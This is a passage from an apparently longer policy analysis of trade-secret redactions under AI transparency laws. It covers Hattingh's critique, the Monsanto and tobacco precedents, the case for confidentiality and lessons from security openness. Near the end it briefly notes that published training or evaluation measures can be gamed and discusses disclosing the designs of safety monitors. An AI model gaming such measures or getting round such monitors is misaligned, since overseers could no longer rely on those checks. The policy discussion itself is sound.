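Companies have more to remove from a detailed account of a particular model. OpenAI, for example, cut raw reasoning and training details from the Hugging Face report. The investigators chose to mark those gaps. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions only in documents they publish to comply with the act.

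A company can even keep secret how much computing power it used to train a model, which determines whether the state laws cover it. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If its figures include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the legal definition does, those models aren't frontier models under either state's law, so neither law requires a transparency report for them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could withhold both the model's risks and the amount of computing power that exempted it.

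California may change the definition. Its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

### The argument that the exemption has no limit

Hattingh (2025) criticised four state bills, including earlier versions of the California and New York laws, in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection, but objected that the definition of a trade secret covers almost anything valuable that a company keeps to itself, including system prompts, research ideas and the amount of computing power it uses. Even the fact that a company has achieved or is pursuing a certain capability could qualify.

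This last possibility matters most before a model's release, when its abilities can stay hidden for months and the public learns least about it under the state laws. Once the model is on sale, customers can test it, so its abilities are unlikely to stay secret for long.

Hattingh's precedents come from industries where the secrets also affected people's health or liberty. Fracking companies claimed secrecy for the chemicals they used, cigarette makers for their ingredients, and software companies for algorithms used in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence informed by such software, although the defendant could not find out how it had calculated his risk score.

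Hattingh expected two kinds of harmful redaction. A company might remove a genuine trade secret that readers need, such as an entire testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic idea. It might also remove information that would not legally qualify as a trade secret, because nobody was likely to challenge the redaction. He wrote before SB 53 took effect, so he argued from companies' incentives and from other industries, not from redactions made under these laws.

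He also feared that generous exemptions now would make stricter laws harder to pass later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court's Monsanto ruling applied this to trade secrets. Protection depended on what the company could reasonably expect, so the government could not freely disclose data submitted under a promise of secrecy. Data submitted after the law changed, without that promise, was not protected.

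In 2002 a federal appeals court extended this protection to a case without an explicit promise. It struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had traditionally been able to keep them secret. AI companies could similarly argue that years of unrestricted redaction led them to expect secrecy.

Hattingh proposed that a company should not be able to claim trade secrecy for information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. He also proposed that companies send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already allow such challenges. Neither California nor New York adopted his proposals.

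His public-interest exception would help people judging a risk more than researchers who want to copy a safety method. Readers can often understand how well a safeguard works without the details required to build it, so a company could still argue that the public does not need those details.

### The case for protecting secrets

A company that pays to develop a better safety test gains less from it if it has to disclose the test to competitors. A law that forced companies to publish safety methods but let them keep capability methods secret could make safety research a worse investment. Publication can also help attackers, so both state laws treat cybersecurity and public safety as separate grounds for redaction.

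Secrecy may also help employees describe weaknesses candidly in internal reports, since they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Delaney and colleagues found that legal liability may already discourage some research on how models fail. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

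The candour argument is plausible, but it justifies confidentiality better than it justifies redaction. An engineer can describe a weakness in full to a regulator that must keep it secret, as the EU expects. California asks companies only for summaries of their internal-use assessments, even though its emergency office must let only staff who need to know see them. The investment argument is also weaker for withholding information from a regulator, which doesn't compete with the company, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

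### Did openness harm the computer security industry?

Companies once made similar objections to openness in computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the field came to reject the idea that hiding a system's design is enough to protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Its users would need to keep only the key secret, and they could change the key.

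Researchers who find a flaw in a product now usually tell its maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. Many companies pay for such reports, although in earlier decades they often responded with legal threats. NIST, the American standards agency, chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description of its method. Companies then use the winning methods in products whose wider design they keep secret.

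Hall and colleagues observe that this openness grew despite warnings that it would harm innovation, and that it does not appear to have crippled the industry. They also think the field benefited from taking longer to test its products. These judgements come from experience and don't measure how much companies would have invested under other rules. Much of the openness also came from professional customs, outside researchers and competitions, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of laws that force companies to disclose their own methods.

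The comparison with encryption is more useful for judging claims about attackers than claims about competitors. If a company says a safeguard would fail once people knew how it worked, Kerckhoffs' principle suggests the safeguard is too weak to rely on alone. But an encryption method can be public because its users still have their secret keys, whereas a training recipe has no separate key, so a competitor who learns it has what the company wanted to protect.

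Hall and colleagues identify other differences between AI and security. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so a description of the design leaves much unexplained. Publishing the measure developers use to train or judge a model can also make that measure easier to game, as Kaplan warned about perplexity. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security, where publishing the design does not in itself make a system less useful.

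NIST's competitions suggest a narrower disclosure rule than any of the three existing ones. If a company relied on a monitor or classifier to justify releasing a dangerous model, a law could require it to publish that component's design but let it keep the model's architecture and weights private. Google and Anthropic have already published their probe designs this way. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model whose safety comes from its training recipe.
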